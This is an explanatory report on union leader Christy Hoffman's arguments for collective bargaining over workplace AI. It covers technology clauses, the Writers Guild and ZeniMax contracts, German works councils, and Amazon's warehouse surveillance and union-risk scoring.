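# Christy Hoffman on AI at work: collective bargaining, surveillance and the sharing of gains

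## Who Christy Hoffman is and where the argument comes from

Christy Hoffman is an American trade unionist and lawyer. Since 2018 she has been general secretary of UNI Global Union (UNI), an international federation of service-sector unions based in Nyon, Switzerland. Since at least November 2023 she has argued in articles, speeches and interviews that workers should negotiate with their employers over how AI enters the workplace, and that they need unions to do it. They would do this through collective bargaining, in which a union and an employer negotiate a binding agreement on pay and conditions.

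At an April 2024 consultation of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, Hoffman said that AI had plenty of upsides but that workers would not see them without a place at the bargaining table (UNI Global Union, 2024). Her confidence in bargaining goes back to a factory job more than forty years ago. Her current position gives her a large audience but rather little power to bargain directly.

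### UNI and the powers of its general secretary

UNI is a federation of unions, and workers belong to those unions rather than to UNI itself. Journalists tend to simplify this. Context's *Q&A*, an October 2025 interview, first introduces Hoffman as the head of a union of 20 million people and only later describes UNI as a federation. The usual figure of more than 20 million workers in 150 countries comes from UNI and refers to the people its affiliates represent.

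Hoffman described UNI's structure to Molly Kinder, who studies AI and work at Brookings, a Washington think tank, in *Workers must have a seat at the AI bargaining table* (2025). UNI sorts its affiliates into 10 sectors and runs four regional teams. The workers they represent include call centre staff, cashiers, bank employees, television writers, security officers, postal workers and tech workers. AI became an issue for UNI's affiliates early because they cover finance, media and customer service, which Kinder said are among the fields most exposed to generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content.

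Many of the workers Hoffman talks about have no union. In June 2025 she addressed the International Labour Conference, the yearly assembly of the United Nations' labour agency. *UNI GS at ILC* (UNI Global Union, 2025) gives the full speech. She called the workers UNI's affiliates represent "the lucky ones", with formal jobs and a collective agreement, but also "a shrinking island in a rising sea". She said those outside this group include carers who live on stipends and platform workers who label data for AI. UNI classes these labellers and the moderators who screen online content as data supply chain workers. Subcontractors employ many of them.

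When workers have a union, a national union usually negotiates and signs the agreement. The Writers Guild of America, a UNI affiliate, ran the 2023 strike over generative AI and signed the contract that ended it. The Communications Workers of America (CWA) negotiated AI terms with Microsoft's game studio ZeniMax and with the Associated Press. CWA says its chief of staff, Sylvia J. Ramos, then took a report on AI principles to UNI in Geneva. UNI collects such experience and passes it on. In May 2025 it brought more than 80 union leaders from 35 countries to Nyon to discuss AI in banking and insurance, with large banks also present, according to UNI Global Union's *Finance unions gather in Switzerland to confront AI’s impact on the sector* (2025). UNI Global Union reported that Sofia Scasserra, an Argentine researcher who spoke at an earlier UNI conference on AI, also saw a role for the international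 movement where there are no unions, because many of the changes happen there and it can at least lobby governments.

UNI negotiates some agreements itself, with multinational companies. Their main purpose is to secure the right to organise, according to the biography in SAG-AFTRA's *Christy Hoffman*. A local union that has this right can try to bargain over pay, hours or software. Hoffman led the talks for many of these agreements. She also helped to conclude the 2013 Bangladesh Accord on fire and building safety in garment factories, and worked on its renewal and enforcement, according to the speaker profile *Christy Hoffman*. She has spent much of her career replacing promises with signed terms, which helps explain why she puts so little weight on voluntary company principles for AI.

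As the campaign against Amazon in November 2026 shows, a general secretary can gather unions behind a demand and carry it to governments and the press, but cannot make an employer sign an agreement. UNI organised an open letter in which 32 union leaders from 19 countries asked governments to review their contracts with Amazon and to make respect for workers' rights a condition of public contracts. Hoffman spoke for the signatories, as Gruenberg (2026) reported in *On 'Black Friday,' global labor demands ending government ties with Amazon*. The German union ver.di, rather than UNI, called the strikes at German warehouses, according to Bickerton in *Map Shows Where Amazon Targeted by Strikes, Protests on Black Friday Weekend*. An Amazon spokesperson described the protests as "low key" and said they had no effect on operations.

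After Smith College, Hoffman became a shop steward for the machinists' union IAM, representing co-workers in dealings with management. She later worked as an organiser and then, with a law degree from New York University, as counsel to American unions including the mineworkers, the Teamsters and the service employees. She became UNI's deputy general secretary in 2009 and was elected general secretary in June 2018, as Education International's *UNI Global Union elects Christy Hoffman as General Secretary* (2018) records. Delegates re-elected her unanimously at UNI's congress in Philadelphia in August 2023, and she was still in office at the end of November 2026.

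### The jet engine factory

The story Hoffman tells most often begins in the late 1970s. For eight years she operated a vertical turret lathe, a large machine that cuts metal, in a jet engine factory. The operator guided the cut by turning wheels by hand all day. Then the company brought in numerical control, in which coded instructions move the cutting tool. Operators no longer had to turn the wheels, but they still had to set up the job, check the quality of the parts and do many other tasks.

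Hoffman gave the fullest account in a speech to the OECD's Global Forum on Technology, which TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, quoted at length in *OECD Technology Forum*. Many of her co-workers, almost all of them men, feared that the new controls would strip the job of its skill. Hoffman was glad to be rid of the physical labour and found the change "liberating". She said she was not afraid for her job, because the machine added to what she could do and she had a union. Her co-workers elected her to the negotiating committee, and in 1982 she negotiated her first technology clause, a term in a collective agreement that governs how an employer may introduce new technology.

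Hoffman describes its contents most exactly in *Why empowered workers are vital for reaping the full benefits of AI*, a January 2024 article for the World Economic Forum (WEF). The employer had to give advance notice of new technology, which gave the union time to understand the machines and to negotiate over job and income security, health and safety, staff training and the assignment of work. Other manufacturing unions won the same commitments. In a keynote in Washington in November 2023, Hoffman said the union had also pushed for a chance to suggest how best to use the machines, and that in the longer term it wanted a share of the gains from the new efficiency (UNI Global Union, 2023).

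As Hoffman describes it, the clause was mostly procedural. It required the employer to announce a change and discuss its consequences. She mentions no guaranteed headcount or fixed share of the savings. Any share was left to pay bargaining, and in the keynote she recalled massive strikes over pay in the car industry of the period, when manufacturers needed fewer people to build cars.

Almost every item has a counterpart in what Hoffman now asks of employers who adopt AI.

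| The union's aims in the factory | Hoffman's demands on AI | Source of the AI demand |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of new machines | Notice before an employer introduces AI, with time for workers to assess it | Brookings |
| Talks on job and income security | Every other step considered before an employer displaces anyone | Context |
| Talks on health and safety | The same, with mental health included | TUAC |
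| Training and assignments | Training on the job, for jobs that exist | Brookings |
| A chance to suggest how to use the machines | A part in decisions about how the employer uses the technology | Context |
| A share in the gains from efficiency | Higher wages and shorter hours | Context |

Hoffman treats algorithmic management, software that assigns, monitors, evaluates or disciplines workers, as an intermediate case between the lathe and generative AI. Unions used the same methods there to win limits on surveillance and discipline. Her WEF article also recommends social dialogue, meaning consultation or negotiation among employers, workers' representatives and often governments. She also points to works councils, bodies elected by a firm's employees with legal rights to information, consultation and, on some matters, consent. At the OECD forum she asked for sectoral bargaining, which sets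 terms for a whole industry instead of one employer.

The factory is a single example, and the evidence for it is Hoffman's own memory. She took part in the events and has a case to make, and in these accounts she neither names the company nor quotes the clause. She dates the new controls to the 1980s in some accounts, to the late 1970s in others, and to both in the podcast, but these small differences matter little. It matters more that the WEF article leaves out her co-workers' fear for their skills, because someone who read only that article would think the workers had welcomed the machines more than they did.

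At the OECD forum, Hoffman compared the lathe operators in her story with the Luddites, the English textile workers who fought the arrival of mechanical looms in the early nineteenth century. She said the Luddites had wide support but lost because they had too little power. In her account, Parliament made their campaign a capital offence and the authorities executed nearly 50 men. She also said, without giving a source, that wages took more than a century to catch up with economic growth. She concluded that organised workers can turn a new machine to their advantage, while unorganised workers suffer from it.

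But the two cases differ in the technology as well as in the presence of a union. The looms did the weavers' work, while numerical control left a job for the lathe operator. The comparison therefore cannot show whether bargaining saved the factory jobs or whether they would have survived anyway. Hoffman partly concedes this. She said in the same speech that the new machine "did not automate my job", and that the setting in which it arrived "rarely exists today", least of all among the workers whom AI is most likely to affect. Her proposals address both possibilities. She wants easier unionisation, and she wants public policy, such as taxes and wage subsidies, to favour technology that extends what workers can do over technology that replaces them.

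She borrows the term "just transition" from climate policy for those whose jobs do disappear. It is the principle that workers whose jobs are changed or removed should not bear the burden of a change that benefits others. A clause like the 1982 one would give these workers warning and a negotiation, but whether they got another job would depend on what their union could win in the time available.

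### The public record

Hoffman's views on AI are spread over a dozen or so texts of uneven quality. The complete ones are the World Economic Forum article of January 2024, the International Labour Conference speech of June 2025, the Brookings transcript of 16 July 2025 and the interview with Context at the Thomson Reuters Foundation's Trust Conference in October 2025. The transcript is the most useful because Hoffman answers questions in detail. In it, she also separates a view of her own from the federation's line, telling Kinder that her wish to make it more expensive for American employers to dismiss people is "personal to me". Her author page on the Forum's website also lists an article on digital trust, whose title links ethical technology with empowering workers.

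The OECD forum speech exists in two long versions, and comparing them shows how UNI edits its leader's words. UNI Global Union's *Hoffman at OECD tech forum* (2024), published on 25 September of that year, also settles the date, which the advisory committee's page leaves open. UNI's editors dropped Hoffman's remarks on child labour in the mills and on the growth of slavery after the invention of the cotton gin. They moved to the end her warning that people overestimate the short-term changes from AI and underestimate the long-term ones. The argument and most of the wording are the same. This suggests that UNI's press summaries are fairly reliable on what Hoffman argued but less so on what she emphasised.

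For several appearances, the summaries are the main written record. This is least worrying for the Washington keynote of 15 November 2023, at an event of the Open Markets Institute and the AI Now Institute. UNI quoted the speech at length and linked to a recording, and Hoffman reused its closing lines almost word for word in the WEF article two months later, saying that unions know how to do this and "We just need to open the door." The record of the OECD consultation of 10 April 2024 is shorter.

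UNI's releases for the big summits need more careful reading because its press office wrote at least some of them before the event. The first sentence of UNI Global Union's *UNI GS to AI Action Summit* (2025), dated 10 February, describes Hoffman as having already spoken, but the second has "will call on" governments and employers. UNI Global Union's *At WEF in Davos, UNI General Secretary calls for urgent action* (2025), written for the WEF's annual meeting in Switzerland, also announces a speech still to come. The release includes her much sharper remark that employers had moved in two years "from boosting workers to replacing them". These texts are good evidence of the position UNI wanted to present, but they don't record the discussion or what any employer on the panel answered.

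Shortly before the January 2026 Davos meeting, Dludla (2026), in *UNI Global Union warns of AI-driven job losses, rising techno-authoritarianism*, quoted a statement by Hoffman at length. She called for new taxes and public investment to meet the costs of disruption, and for employers to stop resisting unions. During the meeting, she told reporters that selling AI as a productivity tool often meant "doing more with fewer workers", as Dawn's *‘Jobs, jobs, jobs’ the AI mantra in Davos* reported. In the earlier statement, Hoffman also identified the chief obstacle to repeating what her union did in 1982. White-collar and tech employees are among the first to feel the effects of AI, she said, and most of them have no collective agreement to which a technology clause could be added.

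## How Hoffman wants AI to be negotiated at work

Where workers have a union, Hoffman wants their employer to open talks before it installs an AI system. On a World Economic Forum panel, she said this requires collective bargaining, advance notice, a joint risk assessment, and training (Dobrygowski and Moschos, *Why workers must be at the centre of the digital trust agenda*). In interviews she describes the order in which these would happen, though she leaves some of the steps vague.

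### From notice to review

Notice comes first because a union needs time to find out what a system does. Hoffman told Brookings that when someone at an earlier Forum meeting asked how much notice she wanted, she answered, "let's say three months". An employer's representative from Germany replied that her company could never give its works council so little. Hoffman seems to have picked the figure on the spot. Some American unions already have more. The Culinary Union, which represents hospitality workers in Las Vegas, has won six months' notice of new technology, according to NOTUS's *Labor Unions Can’t Keep Up With AI*.

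Union and management would then assess the risks together, though Hoffman says little about how. She told Kinder that a shop steward does not need to understand how a large language model works and can rely on instinct about what is fair. Instinct may be enough to see that people who handle more calls should earn more, but it is less useful for judging how many jobs a system will remove over the next three years. Partnership on AI's *These 3 Agreements Secured AI Protections for 30,000 Union Workers* describes negotiations in Ireland, Italy and Pennsylvania in which union leaders relied on technical help from allied unions, federations or academics. UNI offers some help of this kind through a database of AI clauses in collective agreements, which OECD Global Deal's *Responsible adoption of artificial intelligence through collective bargaining agreements* recommends as a source of good practice.

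The negotiations would cover job security, safety and training, including who gets trained. Hoffman fears that employers will find it cheaper to hire new people than to retrain existing staff, so she wants workers whose jobs disappear to move into other positions at the same employer. Her model is a Finnish bank whose union told her about a year of workshops and training, in which the two sides looked for both opportunities and anxieties. She said everyone was "super happy" at the end, although many jobs had changed dramatically. Her account is second-hand, from the union, and she did not name the bank.

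Her list has no separate step for review after deployment. This is a gap because a supplier can change AI software every few weeks, unlike a lathe, which stays much the same once installed. The Culinary Union has dealt with this most directly. In 2023 it won the right to bargain again over notice, training and severance if the employer adds AI to a technology they have already negotiated.

### What the agreements contain

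Hoffman's main example is the contract that ended the Writers Guild's 2023 strike. Under the terms set out in WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, software does not count as a writer, so nothing it produces can count as literary material. A company cannot give a writer an AI-generated script and pay only the lower rewrite fee. Writers may use AI if the company consents, but the company cannot require them to. It must also tell them when material it gives them contains AI output.

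The contract left open whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts, but the guild reserved the right to argue that they may not. Hoffman wrote that the two sides would meet twice a year to consult on AI. More exactly, they meet at least twice a year if the guild asks, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023).

In April 2026 the guild's members ratified a successor contract with 90.38% in favour (WGA, 2026). It keeps the 2023 protections and adds one on AI training. According to WGA's summary of the deal, a company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system must notify the guild in writing, and the guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. The contract does not guarantee writers a share of the money. It runs until May 2030, which is a long time given how fast the technology is changing.

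Microsoft's agreement at ZeniMax is mostly about procedure. Under a clause quoted in a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2023), Microsoft must inform the union whenever AI or automation "may impact work performed" by its members and, if the union asks, negotiate over the impact. The quoted wording sets no notice period and gives the union no veto. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) describes the contract as requiring AI to support workers and not replace them, which is stronger than the clause Bloomberg quoted.

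In January 2024 Hoffman wrote that Microsoft had signed a collective agreement, but the company and the union had only a tentative deal on one article of a future contract. CWA reported that the workers ratified the whole contract in June 2025, after more than two years of bargaining, and Insider Gaming reported that it kept the AI terms. A first contract can therefore take many times longer than the three months' notice Hoffman has in mind.

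Some unions have won firmer limits. The Associated Press journalists' contract bars the company from using AI to dismiss an employee, eliminate a position or cut benefits, according to CWA. The NewsGuild, the CWA affiliate that represents them, told Axios that 85 to 90 of its contracts have explicit AI terms. Long-term job loss is harder to bargain over, and Partnership on AI concluded from its three cases that unions may need more outside help to design adequate protection against it.

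### Why company principles are not enough

The ZeniMax agreement includes six AI principles that Microsoft had already published. CODE-CWA, the union's campaign to organise technology and video game workers, lists them as fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency and accountability. Before the contract, an employee who thought a system unfair could complain to Microsoft; now the union can also file a grievance, and contracts of this kind often allow it to take an unresolved grievance to an outside arbitrator. CWA's president, Claude Cummings Jr., told Bloomberg that Microsoft "is bound to follow through". An arbitrator would still have to decide what "fair" means, so the duties to notify and negotiate are probably easier to enforce than the principles.

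Hoffman made the same case more generally when the OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019, saying that the use of AI "should not be self-regulated and left to the big tech companies", as UNI Global Union reported. The best evidence for her view comes from the news site Politico, where management introduced AI reporting tools without the union's permission and the tools made errors. According to Axios, the journalists forced the company into arbitration and management dismantled the tools. A published set of principles would not have given the journalists a way to force arbitration.

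Hoffman still sees a role for principles. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, more than 70 employers signed a voluntary pledge on trustworthy AI at work. Hoffman praised the signatories and called the pledge a complement to regulation and "not a replacement" for it, according to UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025). A month earlier, the World Economic Forum article *Digital trust* had gone further, recommending that business leaders, regulators, workers and unions jointly write and apply a standard set of principles. The Forum lists the article under Hoffman's name, but it may have co-authors, so it is weaker evidence of her views than an interview.

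UNI published its own *10 Principles for Ethical Artificial Intelligence* in 2017, the year before Hoffman became general secretary. This is mostly consistent with her view, because she objects to principles that a company writes, interprets and polices alone. According to the OECD's *Top 10 Principles for Ethical AI*, UNI tells unions to write its principles into collective agreements, which makes them bargaining demands. The *Digital trust* article likewise says that shared guarantees can bring change only if unions take part.

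### The German example

Hoffman often points to Germany as a country where workers already have this kind of power. She told Brookings that a works council can ultimately block a technology but rarely does, because it wants the technology to succeed. She told Context that the councils have "a very explicit mandate to bargain around technology".

German law is narrower than this suggests. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technical equipment designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts also apply the rule to equipment that is merely capable of such monitoring. Since most workplace software records who did what, the rule covers many AI tools, but not all. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court declined to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer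 had no access to the data.

If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board makes a decision that takes the place of an agreement. Each side appoints the same number of members, and a neutral person chairs the board. A works council can therefore delay a system and win conditions on its use, but it cannot keep the system out if the board approves it.

The council's rights are weaker when its concern is jobs. Section 90 requires the employer to inform and consult the council about plans to use AI, but the employer makes the decision. When AI leads to large-scale redundancies, the council can usually obtain a social plan (compensation and other help for those affected), and the conciliation board can impose one. Neither can forbid the redundancies, so the German veto does not cover job losses, where the white-collar workers Hoffman worries about most would want it.

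Her claim about resources is better supported. Since 2021 the Act has treated an outside expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess AI, and the employer pays for the expert. She is also right that works councils have long been involved with technology. A 1920 law required them to help introduce new working methods, although their binding right over monitoring equipment dates only from 1972.

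Hoffman told Brookings that "so many studies" show that technology is more successful when workers help introduce it, but she named none. Research on whether works councils encourage adoption is mixed. In *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?*, Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019) used a 2016 survey of German workplaces and found that those with a works council had less digital technology on average. But the councils seemed to encourage it where many employees did physically demanding work, which fits Hoffman's own experience at the lathe.

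Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, studied more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries and found that those with employee representatives were more likely to use robots and data-analysis software. This is a correlation, but together the two studies are evidence against the fear that worker representation generally keeps new technology out. Neither study measured whether the technology worked better, so they do not establish Hoffman's stronger claim that representation makes it more successful.

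### Workers without a union

The main objection to Hoffman's approach, which Kinder raised in the Brookings interview, is that most of the people who need it cannot use it. More than 95% of American workers in the jobs that AI is likely to change most do not belong to a union, a gap that Kinder and two colleagues call "the Great Mismatch". According to Axios, unions represented 11.2% of American workers in 2025, but only 4.4% of those in computer occupations and 1.1% in finance. Education is an exception, at about 36%.

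Hoffman told the OECD in April 2024 that low collective bargaining coverage was the main obstacle (UNI Global Union, 2024). She wants to make it easier to unionise and to expand sectoral bargaining, which would cover people whose own workplace has no union. Both would require new laws in the United States, and she conceded to Kinder that political will is scarce.

Her proposed notice law would help sooner. It would require employers to disclose their plans for AI and give workers some way to object. It would cover people without a union, but they would have nobody to negotiate for them once the notice arrived.

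She also asks technology companies to support bargaining publicly. She thinks it is inconsistent for them to promise that AI will make everyone better off while opposing unions. Microsoft changed its policy and agreed to stay neutral when its video game workers organised, and over 2,000 of them have since joined CWA. But Microsoft announced its labour principles in 2022, when it needed regulators to approve its purchase of the game company Activision Blizzard, so companies without such a reason may not do the same.

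Some people propose technology committees, modelled on health and safety committees, as a quicker remedy for workplaces without a union. Hoffman rejects the idea, and told Kinder that she will "not ever be persuaded" to accept alternatives to unions. This is slightly at odds with her praise for works councils, which are legally separate from unions and cannot call strikes. But a German council has legal rights and usually works alongside a union, while an American committee could have only as much influence as the employer allowed. Even so, a weak committee might be better than nothing for an office worker with no prospect of a union in the next few years, and Hoffman has not really answered that point.

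Having a union does not guarantee a good result either. The United Food and Commercial Workers told NOTUS that it had 12,800 members in 110 Kroger supermarkets around Dallas in 2018. It now has 8,900, and they work 3 million fewer hours. The union links the cuts to software that tracks when shoppers visit each part of a store, though other changes in the business may also have contributed.

### Criticism from union members

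Hoffman assures employers that unions are eager to make new technology work, but some union members think this attitude is the problem. Arria (2026) interviewed several of them for *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, which The Real News Network (2026) republished. They mainly criticise the American Federation of Teachers, which set up an AI training academy with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Lois Weiner, a teacher union activist, said that leaders had made such decisions without an informed debate among members, and that unions should contest the idea that AI is inevitable. Trevor Griffey, a labour historian and an officer of one of the federation's local unions, said the federation had put too much effort into helping teachers adapt and too little into organising them.

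An article in Labor Notes, a publication for union activists, calls AI "a management power grab" and urges workers to block some uses. Hoffman agrees that nothing about AI at work is inevitable, and she told Kinder that the conversation should start before the employer wants to introduce a technology. But she described a conversation about finding uses that benefit everybody, and her process has no obvious point at which workers can refuse outright. A union could use the notice period to organise a refusal, and the writers did strike for nearly 150 days. Whether bargaining leads to resistance or only to adjustment depends on what members are prepared to do, so the complaint about debate inside unions also matters to Hoffman's case.

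### The law on bargaining and notice

In a January 2024 article, Hoffman writes that the effects of technology are a "mandatory subject" of bargaining in the United States, meaning that an employer with a union must negotiate over them. Whether the employer must also negotiate over the decision to adopt a technology depends on the circumstances. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company closing part of its business for economic reasons had to bargain over the consequences for workers, but not over the decision to close.

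The law also requires negotiation in good faith, but not agreement. After a genuine deadlock, an American employer can usually go ahead unless the contract forbids it, whereas in Germany a monitoring system would go to the conciliation board. American law already gave the union a right to bargain over effects, so the main gains from the ZeniMax clause were the explicit promise of notice and the ability to enforce it through a grievance.

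For workers without a union, the closest thing to Hoffman's notice law is the WARN Act of 1988. She told Brookings she was unsure whether it was still in effect, which it is. It generally requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of plant closures and mass layoffs, but not of the technology that leads to them.

Hoffman also cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which said that workers need a seat at the table, "including through collective bargaining". President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. This made little practical difference to bargaining because, as Hoffman had pointed out, the order did nothing about the obstacles to forming a union. Congress has not removed those obstacles since. On 30 November 2026, the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* again urged lawmakers to pass measures such as the PRO Act,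 a long-stalled bill that would penalise employers for retaliating against organisers and send deadlocked first-contract talks to arbitration.

The European Union's AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. High-risk systems include those that recruit staff, allocate tasks based on personal traits or behaviour, or evaluate performance. The duty would not normally cover a tool that only drafts text, even if it changed many jobs. It was due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and Parliament and the member states' governments backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems used in employment. The Act creates no right to bargain, but it allows member states to pass laws more favourable to workers. Hoffman expected European unions to press for a stronger commitment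 to bargaining over technology.

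## What Hoffman says about algorithmic management and hidden AI labour

In her Washington keynote of November 2023, Hoffman distinguished two ways software can raise output. Algorithmic management usually does it by watching workers constantly and pushing them to go faster, often at an unsafe or unsustainable pace. Generative AI could do it by automating some tasks and helping people with others, "rather than just squeezing them to work harder", as UNI Global Union summarised the speech. Her example was a study of call centres where a generative AI tool had shortened calls.

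By July 2025 she had qualified this. "A lot of the gen AI is coupled with surveillance," she told Brookings, again using the example of call centres, where software gives agents answers while monitoring them. Some agents like the coaching, she said, but they dislike having to work harder for the same pay. *AI in contact centers*, a study of these workplaces, likewise attributes closer monitoring and more tailored coaching to the same wave of AI tools. Call-centre companies have also installed monitoring programs in workers' homes, sometimes with cameras that record constantly, according to UNI Global Union's *Rising Together for Decent Work in the Digital Age* (2023).

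Employers see an advantage in the combination. The US Chamber of Commerce argues that performance data allows targeted coaching and training, according to an article republished by Portside. Hoffman's distinction therefore applies better to uses of software than to types of software. A union negotiating over a coaching tool also has to ask who sees the recordings and whether a manager can use them in a disciplinary case.

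### From scanner to warning

Hoffman's main example of algorithmic management is Amazon. In a 2024 interview with IPS Journal, she said the company practises "near-total surveillance" and that other employers often adopt its tools. *The Amazon Panopticon*, a 2021 guide for UNI by Delfanti, Radovac and Walker, explains how the system works in a warehouse.

At the start of a shift, a worker logs in with a handheld barcode scanner or at a workstation computer, which links all later activity to that worker. The device shows the worker which aisle to go to and which item to pick, and records each scan. Software called ADAPT uses these records to calculate how many tasks the worker completes per hour and compares the result with a quota. A quota of 100 items an hour, for example, leaves 36 seconds for each.

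The system also counts "time off task", when the worker is logged off for lunch or a trip to the toilet. Too much of it earns the worker points, and too many points lead to a warning. Temporary workers might not have their contracts renewed. Some workers told Delfanti and colleagues that the system had dismissed people automatically, through a message on the scanner.

Amazon disputes that the targets are harsh. In its reply to a Senate investigation, it said it bases its expectations on what the team at a site is achieving that week, adjusted for the season, and that few people fall short. But a target based on co-workers' speed can rise when some of them have a reason to rush. Fairwork, an Oxford University project that interviewed workers at Amazon's robotic warehouses in Britain, found that people on fixed-term contracts worked fast in the hope of a permanent job, which raised the pace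 expected of everyone.

### Injury and stress

In 2024 UNI Global Union formed a working group on surveillance and freedom of association with the ILAW Network, an international network of lawyers who represent workers. Amazon is the group's main case study. In UNI's announcement, Hoffman said that constant monitoring harms workers' health and safety, adds to their stress and invades their privacy. She also called it "a direct threat to workers' ability to organize".

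The most detailed evidence on injuries is in *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the Senate HELP Committee's majority staff under Senator Bernie Sanders. The staff found that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30 percent more injuries than the industry average in 2023. In each of the previous seven years, Amazon's workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as workers in other companies' warehouses. The first gap is smaller partly because the industry average includes Amazon's own warehouses, which raise it.

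A high injury rate does not show that monitoring causes the injuries. Two internal Amazon studies address this more directly. In one, from 2020, a team working on Project Soteria examined two temporary pandemic policies, which gave workers more time off and paused discipline for those who missed speed requirements. The team found that both policies lowered the risk of injury and asked the company to make them permanent. Amazon's leaders refused because of the possible effect on productivity, according to company documents described by ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*. The pause in discipline matters more to Hoffman's argument, because measurement puts pressure on workers through the threat of discipline.

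The second study, Project Elderwand, identified the number of repetitions beyond which workers who pick items from shelves risked back injuries. Workers regularly exceeded it. According to the Senate HELP Committee, Amazon declined to impose that limit.

Amazon called the Senate report "wrong on the facts". It said its rate of recordable injuries in the United States fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023, while deliveries became faster. Its economists had judged Soteria flawed. A judge in Washington state who heard six weeks of testimony ruled that the state's regulator had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous, and the ruling was upheld on appeal. Amazon also said the 135 workers the committee's staff interviewed were a tiny fraction of a workforce of more than 800,000.

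The court ruling is a real setback for the claim that pace causes injuries, and workers with complaints were probably more likely to contact the committee. But Amazon gave the committee only 285 documents in eighteen months, so the staff had little else to go on. Faster delivery is also weak evidence about the pace of work, because Amazon attributes it to keeping products closer to customers, not to pushing people harder. On Elderwand, Amazon answered that forced breaks had proved ineffective. The committee's staff agreed that short breaks did not help, but objected that Amazon had never adopted the limit on repetitions.

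Hoffman treated the findings as settled. In a statement published by UNI Europa (2024), UNI's European organisation, she said the abuses would not end until Amazon respected its workers' right to bargain. The Senate evidence moderately supports a link between enforced speed and injury, but it does not show whether a union would reduce injuries, because it does not compare Amazon warehouses with and without a collective agreement.

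### Privacy and limits on monitoring

Hoffman's privacy complaint has had some success with regulators. In December 2023 France's data protection authority fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million for an "excessively intrusive system" of monitoring. The authority objected that the system measured interruptions so precisely that workers might have to justify every short break. Amazon disputed the findings and said such systems are standard in the industry. In May 2024, more than 20 union leaders from 11 European countries asked other data protection authorities to follow France, according to UNI Global Union's *Over 20 Union Leaders Demand Europe Crackdown on Amazon’s Invasive Worker Surveillance* (2024). Hoffman said the surveillance was about "control and intimidation".

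Not every court agrees that the practice is unlawful. In February 2023 an administrative court in Hanover overturned a state regulator's ban on the continuous collection of performance data at Amazon's warehouse in Winsen. Privacy law alone may therefore protect workers unevenly, even within the European Union.

Hoffman prefers to set the limits by negotiation. In the 2023 keynote she cited a collective agreement between CWA and AT&T for call centres, and an agreement between Amazon and a German works council on individualised data. These examples show that employers sometimes accept limits, but UNI Global Union's summary doesn't give the terms of either agreement, so it is unclear how strict the limits are. She later told IPS Journal that some works councils had managed to reduce daily quotas.

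In Germany, Amazon still refuses to sign a collective agreement with ver.di, but it has to negotiate with works councils over monitoring equipment. American workers have no such right unless they win it in a contract, and Hoffman also supports legislation in the United States. She said in the keynote that surveillance should not be continuous and that all workers should get breaks. Several states have passed laws on warehouse quotas. California's, from 2021, requires employers to tell workers their quotas in writing and forbids quotas that prevent them from taking breaks. In 2024 the state fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give the written notice. Amazon replied that it had no fixed quotas.

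### Surveillance and union organising

Hoffman's claim about organising is harder to test, since a union drive can fail for many reasons. The best-known American case is the 2021 vote at Amazon's warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, where workers rejected the union by 1,798 votes to 738. Hoffman told IPS Journal that unlawful tactics by Amazon had so tainted the election that the government threw out the result. The main ground for that decision was unrelated to algorithms. Amazon had arranged for a ballot mailbox to be installed outside the warehouse. Amazon said its employees had overwhelmingly chosen not to join the union and called the decision disappointing.

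In a 2025 paper in the journal Socius, the sociologist Teke Wiggin examined algorithmic management in the Bessemer campaign. Wiggin found that Amazon sent anti-union messages through the devices and apps workers needed for their jobs. It also relaxed its enforcement of productivity rules during the campaign, which Wiggin calls "algorithmic slack-cutting". This supports Hoffman's broader point that algorithmic management gives the employer an advantage in a union drive, although here the advantage came partly from easing pressure on workers. A study of one warehouse cannot show how many votes these tactics changed.

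The workers Fairwork interviewed in Britain said AI and robotics had left them feeling more isolated. This isolation makes it harder to form a union, according to 404 Media's *Amazon’s AI Warehouses Isolate Workers and Hinder Union Organizing, New Report Finds*. The layout of a robotic warehouse may hinder organizing as much as the monitoring does, because workers who stand alone at a station have few chances to talk.

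Documents disclosed in Canada in 2026, during a dispute with the union Unifor, are more direct evidence of what Amazon wants to know. Unifor represents workers at an Amazon warehouse in Delta, British Columbia. Amazon uses a model called Atlas to estimate the risk of union activity at each site. Rosenblum (2026) reports in *Amazon Is Deploying AI to Spy on Its Workers and Bust Unions* that the model draws on hundreds of data points, including injuries, staff turnover, local minimum wages, the distance to other workplaces with union activity and the temperature in the building. AI picks out common phrases from Amazon's internal message board and from outside forums such as Reddit. Managers also log events such as workers signing union cards, and each event gets a severity score.

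Novara Media's *Amazon ‘Uses AI in Warehouses to Predict Whether Workers Will Join Unions’* (2026) reported that Atlas combines all this into a score between 100 and 900, with a low score meaning a high risk. The scores fall into five tiers, from tier 5, with no immediate perceived risk, to tier 1, where Amazon considers action imminent. The documents date from 2024 and put 16 warehouses in tier 1, two of them in Britain. At one of the 16, a sorting centre on Staten Island, Atlas listed bathroom breaks, rest breaks, equipment, management and temperature as the main concerns. According to the spreadsheet, the threat at four of the sites was high enough to send in a "rapid response" team.

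The model also uses workers' answers to daily questions on their devices, which partly supports an earlier suspicion. In 2021, Delfanti and colleagues wrote that many workers feared Amazon was using its daily survey, Connections, to watch them. Amazon described the survey as a way to improve workers' experience on the job.

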